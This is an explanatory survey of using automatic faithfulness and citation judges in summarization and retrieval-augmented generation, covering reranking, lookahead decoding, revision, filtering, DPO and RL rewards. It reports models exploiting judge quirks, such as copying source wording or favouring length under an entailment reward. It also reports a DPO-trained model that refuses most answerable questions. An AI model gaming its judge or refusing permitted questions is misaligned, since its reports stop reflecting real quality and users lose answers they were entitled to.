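In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) used four metrics to rerank candidate summaries. FactCC is a classifier that labels summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the article. DAE checks grammatical relations between words, such as who did what, and counts a sentence as an error if the article doesn't support one of them. BS-Fact measures how closely the summary's words match words in the article, and QuestEval compares the answers obtained from each text to the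 same questions.

The team used BART, a summarization model, to generate ten candidates for each article. These are the results on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Higher is better except for DAE, which is an error rate:

| Metric used to choose the summary | FactCC | DAE errors | BS-Fact | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (beam search's first choice) | 23.0 | 63.5 | 89.5 | 37.1 |
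| FactCC | 41.9 | 63.5 | 89.4 | 37.0 |
| DAE | 23.3 | 50.8 | 89.5 | 37.3 |
| BS-Fact | 22.1 | 56.3 | 90.2 | 38.0 |
| QuestEval | 23.1 | 60.4 | 89.6 | 41.2 |
| Composite of all four | 40.1 | 51.5 | 89.8 | 40.1 |

Choosing by FactCC raised the FactCC score by 19 points and left the other three almost unchanged. A developer who looked only at FactCC would see a large improvement that no other metric confirms. Wan and colleagues call this overfitting to one metric, and they built the composite to reduce it. They fitted its weights to human judgements of faithfulness:

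score = 0.29 × FactCC − 0.29 × DAE + 1.97 × BS-Fact + 0.94 × QuestEval − 1.91

Each metric here runs from 0 to 1. A summary usually has to do well on several metrics to get the highest composite score, so a quirk of any one metric matters less. But the composite includes all four metrics in the table, so none of them is a held-out judge of it.

Wan's team also found that the best score among the candidates rose as the beam grew, and concluded that larger beams contain more faithful summaries. The rise is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the highest of a set of noisy scores tends to increase as the set grows, even if the summaries are no better.

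A composite also depends heavily on its weights. *R2VC* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that scores candidates on their evidence and citations:

score = 0.6 × entailment + 0.2 × coverage + 0.1 × consistency + 0.1 × alignment − penalties

Coverage is higher when the evidence is broader. Consistency is high when the generator's verdict matches the entailment model's, and alignment is high when a candidate cites the passages with the highest entailment scores. The penalties apply when contradiction exceeds entailment or when the cited text shares few words and numbers with the claim. Without penalties, a weakly supported candidate can score higher than a strongly supported one. A candidate with an entailment score of 0.3 and full marks on everything else gets 0.58, while one with an entailment score of 0.9 and zero on everything else gets 0.54.

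### Looking ahead while decoding

If all ten candidates share an early mistake, reranking cannot remove it. Wan and colleagues therefore also used a faithfulness score to choose each token, a method they call lookahead:

score of a token = log P(text up to and including the token | article) + w × h(completed summary, article)

The system considers the five most probable next tokens. For each one, it completes the summary with greedy decoding and calculates h, the faithfulness of the completed summary. If a developer generates several continuations for each token, the formula uses the highest h. The team used BS-Fact for h and chose the weight w on development data, setting it to 55 for XSum and 25 for CNN/DailyMail.

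Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, so their log-probabilities differ by 0.69. With a weight of 55, the less probable token ranks higher if its completed summary scores at least 0.013 more on BS-Fact. That margin is as large as the average difference on XSum between beam search with and without lookahead.

The system completes the summary first because faithfulness metrics work poorly on unfinished text. "George Harrison was 25 when" is not yet a claim to check against a source, and it may match the source even if the ending turns out to be wrong. When Wan's team scored only the text written so far, greedy decoding's DAE error rate on XSum fell from 65.4% to 64.1%. It fell to 60.5% when they scored completed summaries. *Think&Cite* (2024) describes a search that avoids scoring half a claim by adding whole sentences instead of tokens. After each sentence, it scores the quality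 of the text and the relevance of the citations.

Human raters then checked 200 summaries per method from each dataset. The table compares the share they found free of factual errors with the DAE error rate on the full test sets:

| Decoding method | XSum, DAE errors (%) | XSum, error-free to raters (%) | CNN/DailyMail, DAE errors (%) | CNN/DailyMail, error-free to raters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
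| Greedy | 65.4 | 45.0 | 8.2 | 92.5 |
| Sampling | 76.2 | 32.0 | 21.6 | 81.5 |
| Beam search | 63.5 | 43.5 | 3.3 | 98.0 |
| Beam search, composite reranking | 51.5 | 49.5 | 1.9 | 98.5 |
| Beam search, lookahead | 50.0 | 56.5 | 1.7 | 98.5 |

On XSum, the raters confirmed the gain from lookahead. With 200 summaries, chance would not easily explain lookahead's 13-point improvement over beam search, but it could easily explain reranking's six-point improvement. The two methods had similar DAE error rates, but DAE is part of the composite and was not used in lookahead. This may be why reranking's lower DAE error rate came with a smaller gain in the human ratings. Combining the two methods lowered the DAE error rate to 41.0%, but the raters did not assess that combination.

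On CNN/DailyMail, the raters found almost no errors to fix. Reranking raised the FactCC score from 84.2 to 90.3, but the human evaluation result improved by only one summary in 200.

A summarizer can also become more faithful by copying more. On the 200 XSum articles, lookahead raised the share of error-free summaries by 30% in relative terms and lowered a measure of original wording by 7%, so copying probably explains only part of the gain. Raters picked lookahead's summaries as the most informative more often than any other method's, though they agreed only weakly with one another.

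The main drawback is the time spent on continuations that the system then discards. Lookahead with beam search took 33 hours on the XSum test set of about 11,000 articles, compared with about four hours for beam search alone.

### Training a faster model on the results

To avoid this cost, Wan and colleagues used distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a slower teacher. The teacher wrote summaries of the training articles with reranking or lookahead. The student then trained on both these and the original human-written summaries:

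loss = error on the human summary + λ × error on the teacher's summary

They set λ to 1, which gives both parts equal weight. After training, the student uses greedy decoding and needs no judge. These are the results on XSum:

| Model | DAE errors (%) | QuestEval | Seconds per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, greedy decoding | 65.4 | 36.5 | 0.39 |
| Reranking teacher | 56.3 | 38.0 | 0.77 |
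| Its student | 58.8 | 37.5 | 0.47 |
| Lookahead teacher | 52.5 | 38.7 | 3.00 |
| Its student | 58.0 | 37.9 | 0.49 |

The lookahead student is about six times faster than its teacher and keeps more than half of the teacher's reduction in DAE errors. Both teachers selected text with BS-Fact alone, so DAE and QuestEval are held-out judges, and the students improved on both.

A student can also become the teacher for the next round. After five rounds with the reranking method, DAE errors had fallen to 45.9% and QuestEval had risen to 40.4, but the summaries' word overlap with the human-written ones had fallen from 36.6 to 33.6. The human ratings did not cover the students. BS-Fact scores are higher when a summary's words are similar to the article's, so increased copying could account for some of the later gains.

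### Revising a finished draft

RARR, the revision system by Gao and colleagues, works in four steps, most of which prompt PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters:

1. Write questions that cover every claim in the draft.
2. Search the web with each question and keep the most relevant four-sentence excerpt.
3. Compare the answers that the draft and the excerpt give to the question.
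4. If the answers disagree, edit the draft to match the excerpt.

In one of RARR's prompt examples, a draft says that airflow switches between a sleeper's nostrils about every 45 minutes. One question used to check the draft is how often the switch happens, and the search finds an article that says about every two hours. The editor changes the interval and leaves the rest alone. RARR rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or half the text, to prevent excessive rewriting.

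Searching with a draft's own wording can make a false claim look supported. For example, one draft contained the claim that California produces the most peaches in the United States. A search using that sentence returned an article with the same claim, while a search using the question "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned a newer article that named South Carolina.

An editor could achieve perfect attribution by replacing the draft with a copy of its source. Gao's team therefore also measured preservation:

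preservation = intent × (1 − character edits / length of the draft)

Intent is 1 if annotators judge that the revision fully keeps the draft's original purpose and 0 otherwise, and the second factor cannot fall below zero. The team compared RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor trained on Wikipedia, using the same evidence for both. Attribution is the share of sentences that passed human AIS, and the last column is the harmonic mean of preservation and attribution after editing:

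| Draft and editor | Attribution before → after (%) | Preservation (%) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers, RARR | 35.4 → 43.4 | 83.1 | 57.0 |
| Factual answers, EFEC | 35.4 → 48.3 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| Chains of reasoning, RARR | 24.5 → 31.5 | 84.6 | 45.9 |
| Chains of reasoning, EFEC | 24.5 → 51.7 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Conversation, RARR | 13.2 → 28.3 | 78.1 | 41.5 |
| Conversation, EFEC | 13.2 → 48.7 | 23.7 | 31.9 |

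EFEC scored higher on attribution every time, but often by cutting a passage down to one sentence. One draft named the head of an Indian pay commission and said the commission was created in 2014 and reported in 2016. EFEC kept only the creation date, which the evidence supported. RARR kept both sentences and corrected 2016 to 2015. A reader who wants a full answer would prefer RARR's version. A harmonic mean is only one way to weigh attribution against preserving the draft.

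The gains are reliable because human raters measured them. RARR's AutoAIS score on the factual answers improved by a similar amount, from 45.6 to 54.9, but these scores were about ten points higher than the human ratings.

Even after revision, more than half of the sentences in each set were not fully supported. RARR edits a claim only if the evidence disagrees with it, so it usually leaves in claims for which it finds no relevant evidence. Revision could do much better and still preserve most of the text. When the researchers themselves edited 30 of the factual answers until every sentence had support, they preserved 88% of the text.

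Poor evidence and narrow edits also cause mistakes. RARR changed a television series' original network from NBC to MeTV because a page advertised reruns on MeTV. In another case, a draft argued that Homer Simpson can count to five on one hand because he has five fingers. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but kept the conclusion that he can count to five. Without the comparison step, the editor made more unnecessary changes, and the automatic attribution score on the factual answers fell from 54.9 to 50.6.

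Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate*, replaced RARR's questions with short factual statements taken from the draft. Their system, FIDES, searches for evidence on each statement and then combines the evidence for each sentence. On factual answers from GPT-3.5, its automatic attribution score rose from 0.665 before editing to 0.681 afterwards, while the team's version of RARR rose from 0.508 to 0.556. FIDES already scored higher before editing, which suggests that most of its advantage came from finding and combining evidence. These scores show that the attached evidence improved, but give little indication of whether FIDES made the answers themselves better.

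### Dropping, rewriting or withholding claims

If a claim scores below the judge's threshold, a system can delete it, rewrite it or withhold the whole answer. The threshold determines how often this happens. Suppose a draft contains ten claims, seven of which are supported by the sources. The judge gives the supported claims scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.82, 0.74, 0.63 and 0.40, and the unsupported ones 0.86, 0.55 and 0.15.

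| Minimum score | Claims shown | Shown claims with support | Supported claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10 | 7 of 10 (70%) | 7 of 7 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 7 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 7 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 7 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removes one unsupported claim and two supported ones. At 0.9, every remaining claim is supported, but the text has lost more than half of its supported claims.

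Deletion can also make the remaining sentences unclear. If a filter removes the sentence that names "Wonderwall Music", a reader can no longer tell what "it" refers to in "He was 25 when it came out".

*VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by rewriting the answer after filtering it. A language model first answers a question from five retrieved passages, and an entailment model removes every sentence that its cited passages do not support. The language model then answers again from each useful passage separately, and the entailment model filters those answers too. Finally, the language model merges the surviving sentences and their citations into one answer. This can take 12 calls to the language model, compared with one for an ordinary answer. The merged answer is not filtered, so it can contain new errors.

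The team tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Average citation F1, which combines citation recall and precision, was 6 to 12 points higher than with ordinary prompting. Average correctness changed by less than one point, but on open-ended "how" and "why" questions, correctness fell by one to two points for every model.

The entailment checks improved the citations but did not make the answers more correct. Turning them off lowered Llama 3 8B's citation F1 on ambiguous factual questions from 77.7 to 68.9, while correctness stayed at 41.6.

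This gain needs to be checked with a different judge, because ALCE's citation metrics normally use the same entailment model that VeriCite uses as its filter. One VeriCite experiment partly addresses this problem by replacing the filter with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general language model. On 200 questions, citation F1 was 79.2 with DeepSeek-R1 and 80.1 with the entailment model, so the high score does not depend on filtering and scoring with the same model. The entailment model also took much less compute to run. When Llama 3 8B checked its own sentences, citation F1 was only 73.0.

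*SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) applies a similar check to full fact-checking articles. The system chooses evidence so that no single document dominates, writes the article, and then uses an entailment model to check its citations.

For longer reports, a system can check one section at a time and rewrite the parts that fail. Singh (2026), in *RH-RAG*, designed such a system for organizations that cannot send confidential documents to an outside company. It runs on two 16-gigabyte graphics cards with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One model plans the report and writes each section from retrieved passages. Another splits the section into claims, and an entailment model checks each claim against five passages. The system then calculates

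coverage = supported claims / all claims

If coverage is at least 0.8, the system accepts the section, even though up to a fifth of its claims may have failed. Otherwise it searches for new evidence on the failed claims and revises the sentences that contain them, up to three times.

Singh measured the results with SummaC and AlignScore, neither of which the system uses for its own checks. On financial reports, removing the checker lowered AlignScore from 78.5 to 74.2 and SummaC from 48.7 to 42.8, with similar drops on novels and legal documents. The checker therefore helps according to automatic judges outside the system, although these judges may share some of its errors. The whole system's advantage is less consistent. On novels, a simpler system without planning or checking had a SummaC score of 46.3, close to the full system's 47.6. Removing the checker lowered the full system's score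 to 41.7.

Raising the required coverage to 0.9 improved both scores slightly but led to more rounds of revision. In legal documents, the entailment model rejected valid claims whose specialist wording did not appear in the retrieved passages. The extra revisions sometimes made the text less fluent without making it more accurate.

Repeated rewriting, like choosing among more candidates, also gives unsupported claims more chances to pass the judge. A threshold that limits errors on first drafts may therefore fail to limit them on revised drafts.

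Withholding the whole answer avoids damaged text and endless rewriting, but a strict rule rejects many good answers. Suppose a judge passes 90% of supported claims, its errors are independent, and the system shows an answer only if every claim passes. The system would then withhold 41% of answers made up of five supported claims.

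## Using a judge to select training examples

Checking each answer as a system writes it takes time and does not improve the language model. Developers can instead run the judge once, before training, and use its verdicts to choose the training examples. This is offline training, because the examples and their labels stay fixed while the model changes. Wan's team, for example, trained student models on summaries that a metric had selected.

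Developers can remove the examples the judge rejects, keep every example but label it with the verdict, or pair better answers with worse ones.

### One question and four answers

Suppose a model receives the Wikipedia paragraph about George Harrison and the question of how old he was when "Wonderwall Music" came out. It samples four answers, and a judge with a threshold of 0.5 scores them:

| Answer | Judge's score | Supported by the paragraph? |
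|---|---|---|
| A. "It came out in November 1968." | 0.97 | Yes |
| B. "He was 25 when it came out in November 1968, and it was the first solo album by a Beatle." | 0.70 | No |
| C. "He was 25 when it came out." | 0.40 | Yes |
| D. "He was 28 when it came out." | 0.05 | No |

The judge wrongly passes B, which repeats much of the paragraph but adds a claim about the other Beatles, and wrongly rejects C, which requires a subtraction.

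A developer who filters the data fine-tunes the model only on A and B. The filter has removed the best answer and kept one that avoids the question and one that contains an unsupported claim.

A developer who uses control codes keeps all four answers and adds a marker to the start of each input, "supported" for A and B and "unsupported" for C and D. The model learns which kind of answer goes with each marker. Once the model is in use, the developer always sets the marker to "supported". The model still trains on C, but with the wrong marker.

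For preference training, the four scores give six pairs. Three of them (A over B, A over D and C over D) correctly rank a supported answer above an unsupported one. B over C ranks an unsupported answer above a supported one, and A over C ranks an evasion above the right answer. The sixth pair, B over D, compares two unsupported answers. Pairs keep some information that a pass/fail label loses, since C still ranks above D.

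### Filtering and control codes

In Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of chats based on Wikipedia sentences, most human replies go beyond the source. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) found in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* that 44% of the dataset's 73,571 training replies used the first person. An entailment model judged only 23% of all the replies to be supported.

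The team did not want to discard so much data, so they trained T5 with three control codes. One gave the entailment model's verdict, another recorded whether the reply used words such as "I", and the third showed whether the share of its words that also appeared in the source was high, medium or low. They also tried resampling, in which the system generates up to ten replies and stops at one that passes all three checks. Human raters scored 100 replies from each model from 1 to 5:

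| T5 model | Entailed, according to the judge (%) | Faithfulness (human) | Relevance (human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 45.1 | 3.66 | 4.84 |
| Resampling only | 74.7 | 4.14 | 4.77 |
| Control codes only | 89.0 | 4.64 | 4.66 |
| Control codes and resampling | 94.0 | 4.42 | 4.82 |
| Trained on filtered data, no codes | 91.9 | not rated | not rated |

The codes produced a large gain that the raters confirmed. Adding resampling raised the judge's score by another five points, but the human faithfulness rating fell.

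The filtered model trained on about 12,000 replies, a sixth of the data, but the judge passed slightly more of its replies than of those from the model that used control codes alone. Filtering may therefore work as well as control codes for a system that should always stay close to its source. The advantage of control codes is that the same model can also chat freely when the developer changes the setting.

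In the later AIS study by Rashkin and colleagues, the model with codes and resampling scored 92.4%, against 39.8% for T5 without controls and 15.6% for the human replies. Resampling probably does not explain the gain, since the codes alone had the higher faithfulness rating in 2021. The model was far more faithful than the people whose replies it was trained on, because it had learned from the codes which of those replies to imitate.

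Some replies became less relevant. When one user said that a poor sense of balance made even riding a bike hard, a GPT-2 version of the controlled model replied that "unicycles have also been used in activities similar to mountain biking or trials", copying the source almost word for word.

### Teaching a model to cite and to check itself

A judge can also create training data that did not exist before. AGREE, a method that Ye, Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation*, needs only questions and a collection of documents:

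1. The language model samples several answers to a question from five retrieved passages.
2. The entailment model from Honovich's group compares each sentence with each passage and adds a citation to the best match if its score is above a threshold.
3. Sentences without a good match go on a list of unsupported statements.
4. The answer with the highest average support becomes the training example, together with its citations and the list.

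The model learns to write the answer, the citations and the list in one pass, so it no longer needs the judge. Ye's team used 4,500 questions to train Google's text-bison model, and compared it with the same model prompted with examples of cited answers:

| Questions | Citation recall, prompted → trained (%) | Correctness, prompted → trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (real search queries) | 52.1 → 67.9 | 47.6 → 50.0 |
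| ASQA (ambiguous questions) | 47.3 → 65.9 | 39.5 → 39.5 |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 22.7 → 60.1 | 20.3 → 20.1 |
| A company's customer support | 30.2 → 55.8 | not measured |

Only Natural Questions was in the training data, so citing generalized to new kinds of questions. As with VeriCite, the citations improved much more than the answers.

After training, the system can also use the list of unsupported statements to search for evidence. For example, when asked where the largest recorded wave occurred, the model named Lituya Bay in Alaska but had no citation. A search for that statement found an article about a 524-metre wave there. Citation recall on ASQA rose from 65.9% to 73.2% with up to four rounds of searching and answering.

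These scores come from the same entailment model that created the training data, and the study had no human ratings to check them. Ye and colleagues also note that this judge is poor at recognizing partial support, so the trained model may prefer citations that support a whole sentence.

In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to assess its own sentences. GPT-4 labeled between 4,000 and 20,000 examples for each type of judgement, including whether a passage supports a sentence fully, partly or not at all. They trained a smaller model, the critic, to imitate these labels, and it agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time on most types. They then used the critic to add judgements to 150,000 training examples, and trained the final model on these to produce both the text and the judgements.

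A Self-RAG verdict comes after a sentence and predicts whether the passage supports it, unlike a control code, which comes before the text and specifies what the model should write. During generation, the model writes a candidate sentence from each of several passages and ranks the candidates using its own verdicts.

On ASQA, the 7-billion-parameter model had 66.9% citation precision and 67.8% citation recall. A model trained on the same questions and answers, without passages or verdicts, scored 5.0% and 7.5%. Much of that gap may come from the first model having learned to use passages. Correctness was about the same, at 30.0% for the first model and 31.0% for the second. When Asai's team gave support more weight in the ranking, citation precision rose but a measure of fluency fell.

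The final model imitates a critic that imitates GPT-4, so it can repeat GPT-4's mistakes and add its own. In a small human evaluation, raters mostly agreed with the model's verdicts. But their ratings of how well its answers were supported excluded answers the model had marked as unsupported.

### The DPO objective

Unlike fine-tuning on selected answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses the answers that lost. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

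loss = −log σ( β × [ log (π(better) / π_ref(better)) − log (π(worse) / π_ref(worse)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, π_ref is the probability that the reference model assigns to it, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The coefficient β controls how far the model can move from the reference model.

When training starts, the two models are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the better answer's probability and halves the worse one's, the bracket becomes log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. If β is 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63.

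The judge's scores affect the loss only by determining which answer is labeled better. A pair with scores of 0.51 and 0.49 therefore counts as much as one with 0.97 and 0.05, although the order of the first pair may be due to noise. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so training can make both answers less probable as long as the worse one's probability falls further.

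### Preference training for factuality

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) built pairs of short biographies and pairs of answers to medical questions. Each text was split into claims, and a small model checked each claim against Wikipedia using FactScore. The text with the larger share of supported claims was labeled the better one in its pair. Ten biographies of one person make 45 pairs, so 296 people gave up to 13,320 pairs without human labels.

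A second version of the method used no sources. For each claim, GPT-3.5 wrote a question and a Llama model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. A wrong claim can score well if the model consistently gives an answer that differs from the claim.

The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

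| Model | Biographies, correct | Biographies, incorrect | Medical, correct | Medical, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Pairs based on Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Pairs based on confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

FactScore both ranked the training texts and scored the results, so Tian's team asked people to check answers from the Llama 1 version. The share of correct claims in biographies rose from 58% to 85% according to human raters and from 67% to 92% according to FactScore. For medical answers, it rose from 66% to 84% with human raters and from 53% to 81% with FactScore. The improvement was real, but FactScore overstated the medical gain by about ten points.

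The writing also became plainer. GPT-4 rated the trained model's text as less conversational in 31 of 40 comparisons, and some biographies no longer put events in chronological order.

This training concerns factuality more than attribution, because the model has to answer from its parameters without seeing the Wikipedia articles. The articles are used only as a reference for ranking.

Training on whole-answer pairs can also penalize correct sentences. If the losing answer contains nine correct sentences and one error, DPO lowers the probability of all ten. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels each sentence and trains only on the correct sentences of the winner and the incorrect sentences of the loser. Existing preference data can also have the wrong winner, for example if people liked a fluent answer that contained an error. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*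 (2026) adds a yes/no factuality label to each answer and uses the labels to correct pairs in which the preferred answer is less factual.

### Preference training for citations

Cao and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Design Choices in Verifiable Generation with Open-source Models*, compared ways of using the same judged outputs. They first fine-tuned models on 4,000 examples of Wikipedia text with citations, then sampled eight outputs for each example and scored all 32,000. One method continued fine-tuning on the highest-scoring output for each example, and the other used DPO on pairs of outputs.

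DPO gave the best overall results, with two exceptions among the combinations of model and generation method. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on questions from outside the training data. The content score measures how much of the reference answer the output contains, and the citation score measures how well the cited passages support it:

| Training | ASQA, content | ASQA, citations | ELI5, content | ELI5, citations |
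|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt with two examples) | 42.1 | 19.8 | 14.6 | 17.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 35.8 | 35.6 | 11.9 | 20.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then best outputs | 36.7 | 49.9 | 12.1 | 31.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 39.4 | 62.0 | 13.9 | 51.3 |

All the training methods improved citations and reduced content, but DPO reduced it the least. DPO's citation scores should be treated with caution because the same entailment model, from Honovich's group, labeled the outputs and evaluated the results.

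The mix of outputs also affected the scores. On the Wikipedia data, four different texts with two sets of citations each gave a content score of 21.8 and a citation score of 71.8. With one text and eight sets of citations, the content score fell to 16.1. With eight texts and one set of citations each, the citation score fell to 50.7. The model seems to need both examples that differ in their text and examples that differ in their citations.

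Cao and Wang also generated four outputs per question and used a trained scorer to pick the best. This helped every model but added little after DPO, and they doubted that it was worth generating the extra outputs. The gain after DPO was probably small because the scorer was trained on the same labels as the DPO model.

### Learning when to refuse

When the retrieved documents do not contain an answer, the supported response is to say so. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, built 19,000 preference pairs that include this case. If the documents support at least one claim in the reference answer, the preferred response combines the supported claims with citations. Otherwise the preferred response is a refusal, and any attempt to answer is rejected, even if it is correct.

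The losing responses were real mistakes by a fine-tuned Llama 2 model. They included inaccurate answers, answers without evidence, unnecessary refusals, redundant citations and citations that did not support the text. Song's team kept the worst half of them.

On ASQA, 64% of the questions were answerable from the documents. Llama 3 8B answered 56% of the questions when its training pairs included unanswerable ones, and every question when they didn't. Its citation F1 was 88.3% with unanswerable questions in the training pairs and 81.4% without them. DPO had a higher overall score than ordinary fine-tuning in 26 of 27 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B on ASQA, the gain came mainly from better citations, since the score for answering and refusing correctly was nearly the same (65.5% with DPO and 66.1% with fine-tuning).

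A model can also learn to refuse too often. On ExpertQA, a set of experts' questions outside the training data, the smaller Llama 3.2 3B answered only 7% of questions after DPO, although the study's scores imply that about 31% were answerable. Its citation F1 was nonetheless high, at 78%.

### Scoring citations by removing text

*SelfCite* (2025) creates its training signal without an entailment model. It removes the cited text from the input and measures how the probability of the generated sentence changes, then does the same with only the cited text left in:

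score = log P(sentence | only the cited text) − log P(sentence | everything except the cited text)

A good citation should be enough to produce the sentence, and the sentence should become unlikely without it. Suppose the model gives "He was 25" a probability of 0.6 with only the Harrison paragraph and 0.05 with the rest of the context. The score is the log of the ratio, log 12, or about 2.5. Developers can then train the model to prefer citations with higher scores, after which it can cite without repeating these tests. ContextCite, an earlier method that *SelfCite* uses for comparison, removes random parts of the context 32 or 256 times.

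This score measures influence, which is closer to the causal link that Wallat and colleagues require of a faithful citation. An entailment model cannot detect that link because it processes only the finished text. But influence does not always match support. If a second passage also gives Harrison's dates, the probability without the cited paragraph might be 0.55, and the score falls to about 0.09 although the citation is sound. The score also falls if the model learned the answer in its earlier training. A passage can also make a sentence more likely without supporting it, just by sharing words with it, as the Batman cartoon summary may have done in Khan and Bhuyan's example.

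### What the model inherits from the judge

When a judge wrongly accepts an answer, the model learns to imitate it. This happens often when few of the candidate answers are supported. In the AIS study's Wizard of Wikipedia sample, only about 16% of the human replies were supported. A judge that accepted 90% of the supported replies and 20% of the unsupported ones would select more unsupported replies than supported ones. The 2021 study's extra checks on pronouns and word overlap probably removed many such errors.

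Random mistakes in the labels may partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but systematic ones do not. If the judge usually passes unsupported sentences that repeat the source's wording, the model will learn from the training data to write them. Song's method reduces this risk for answerable questions by building the preferred responses from reference answers, but few developers have reference answers for every question.

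Wrong rejections are harder to notice because the rejected examples are removed from the data. Judges tend to reject statements that need a calculation, background knowledge or several passages, so the examples that remain are easier on average. Suppose half of a model's supported statements are near-copies of the source and half need an inference, and the judge passes 95% of the near-copies and 60% of the inferences. After filtering, 61% of the supported statements are near-copies. If the retrained model writes in these proportions and the developer repeats the process, the share rises to 71% and then 80%. The judge's average score rises each time, partly because the model attempts fewer difficult statements.

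To detect this, developers need people to label some of the rejected examples as well as the accepted ones. They can also track how many of the remaining examples combine several passages. Even a carefully checked dataset covers only the outputs of the model that produced it. As training changes the model, it may start to make mistakes that appear in none of the examples, and fixed labels cannot correct them.

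## Using a judge as a reinforcement learning reward

In reinforcement learning, the judge scores answers that the policy has just written, so its scores can reflect mistakes that first appear during training. The judge's errors also shape the policy.

### From reference summaries to people

*Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (Pasunuru and Bansal, 2018) used an entailment model as a reward for training a news summarizer. The premise was the human-written summary of each article, on the assumption that this summary followed from the article, so anything that followed from the summary would follow from the article too. Using the whole article as the premise worked less well, probably because the entailment model was trained on much shorter premises.

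The model scored each generated sentence against the human summary, and the reward was

reward = average entailment probability × (tokens in generated summary / tokens in human summary)

The second factor keeps the policy from getting high scores with very short sentences, which are easy to entail. It also rewards length, so a summary 20% longer than the human one gets a 20% higher reward for the same average entailment. The policy had a second reward for including important words from the human summary. Pasunuru and Bansal alternated between the two rewards from one training batch to the next to avoid choosing weights for them.

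The entailment reward alone raised the average entailment score only from 27.2% to 29.0%. Raters compared 100 summaries from the model trained on both rewards with those of an earlier system, and found the new ones more relevant in 55 cases and less relevant in 34. The entailment reward's weakness is that it relies on human summaries. Many of these failed the AIS test, so the reward can favor unsupported claims. It also gives no credit for supported facts that the journalist left out.

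Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, based the reward on human ratings instead. Their system, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter GopherCite, answers a question from web pages that Google Search returns and supports the answer with a word-for-word quote. Raters compared pairs of answers and marked whether each was a plausible reply and whether its quote supported it. A smaller model, trained on about 33,000 rated pairs to predict these ratings, supplied the reward. Like the raters, it received the quote without the rest of the page.

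The team then had raters assess the answers, either one answer per question or the one that the reward model scored highest among 16 or 64. These are the shares that were both plausible and supported:

| System | Factual questions (%) | Requests for explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, one answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| After reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Supervised model, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
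| After reinforcement learning, best of 64 (factual) or 16 (explanations) | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Human answers with evidence | 83.5 | not available |

Reinforcement learning improved single answers by about ten points, but the best-known result, 80%, came from reranking answers from a model trained without it. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made the answers more alike, leaving less to choose from. The sample was also small enough that the gap between 80.0% and 74.8% could be due to chance.

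Bohnet and colleagues criticized this evaluation because it dropped most of the factual questions. Raters could skip items, and the team that ran it kept only the 115 of 307 questions for which every system had a rated answer. The results compare eleven sets of answers, so raters could have caused this loss by randomly skipping about one answer in twelve from each set. But if they mostly skipped confusing answers, 80% is too high for the full set. The comparison between systems is more reliable, since all of them were rated on the same 115 questions.

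Answers could also be false even when a quote supported them. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. For example, GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you "wings" and quoted the company's slogan as support.

### Entailment by the article as the reward

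In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used the first 11-billion-parameter entailment model from Honovich's group as the judge. Its premise was the article, and the reward required no human summaries or ratings. The policy was another T5 model of the same size, already fine-tuned on the BBC summaries in XSum. They used a copy of this fine-tuned model, which they call the anchor model, as the reference for the KL penalty.

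The judge can only score a finished summary, so its reward arrives at the token that ends the text. All earlier tokens get zero from the judge. At the end, the policy receives

judge's reward = log P(entailed | article, summary)

Each token also has a KL term, the logarithm of the anchor model's probability for it divided by the policy's. A weight α combines the two:

reward = (1 − α) × judge's reward + α × KL term

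Added up over the whole summary, this gives

total = (1 − α) × log P(entailed) − α × log (policy's probability / anchor's probability)

Suppose the article is the paragraph about George Harrison, and α is 0.1. Summary A calls "Wonderwall Music" the first solo album by a Beatle. The judge gives it a probability of 0.1, and the policy is as likely to write it as the anchor model. Summary B calls it Harrison's first solo album. The judge gives it 0.9, and the policy is now five times as likely to write it as the anchor model.

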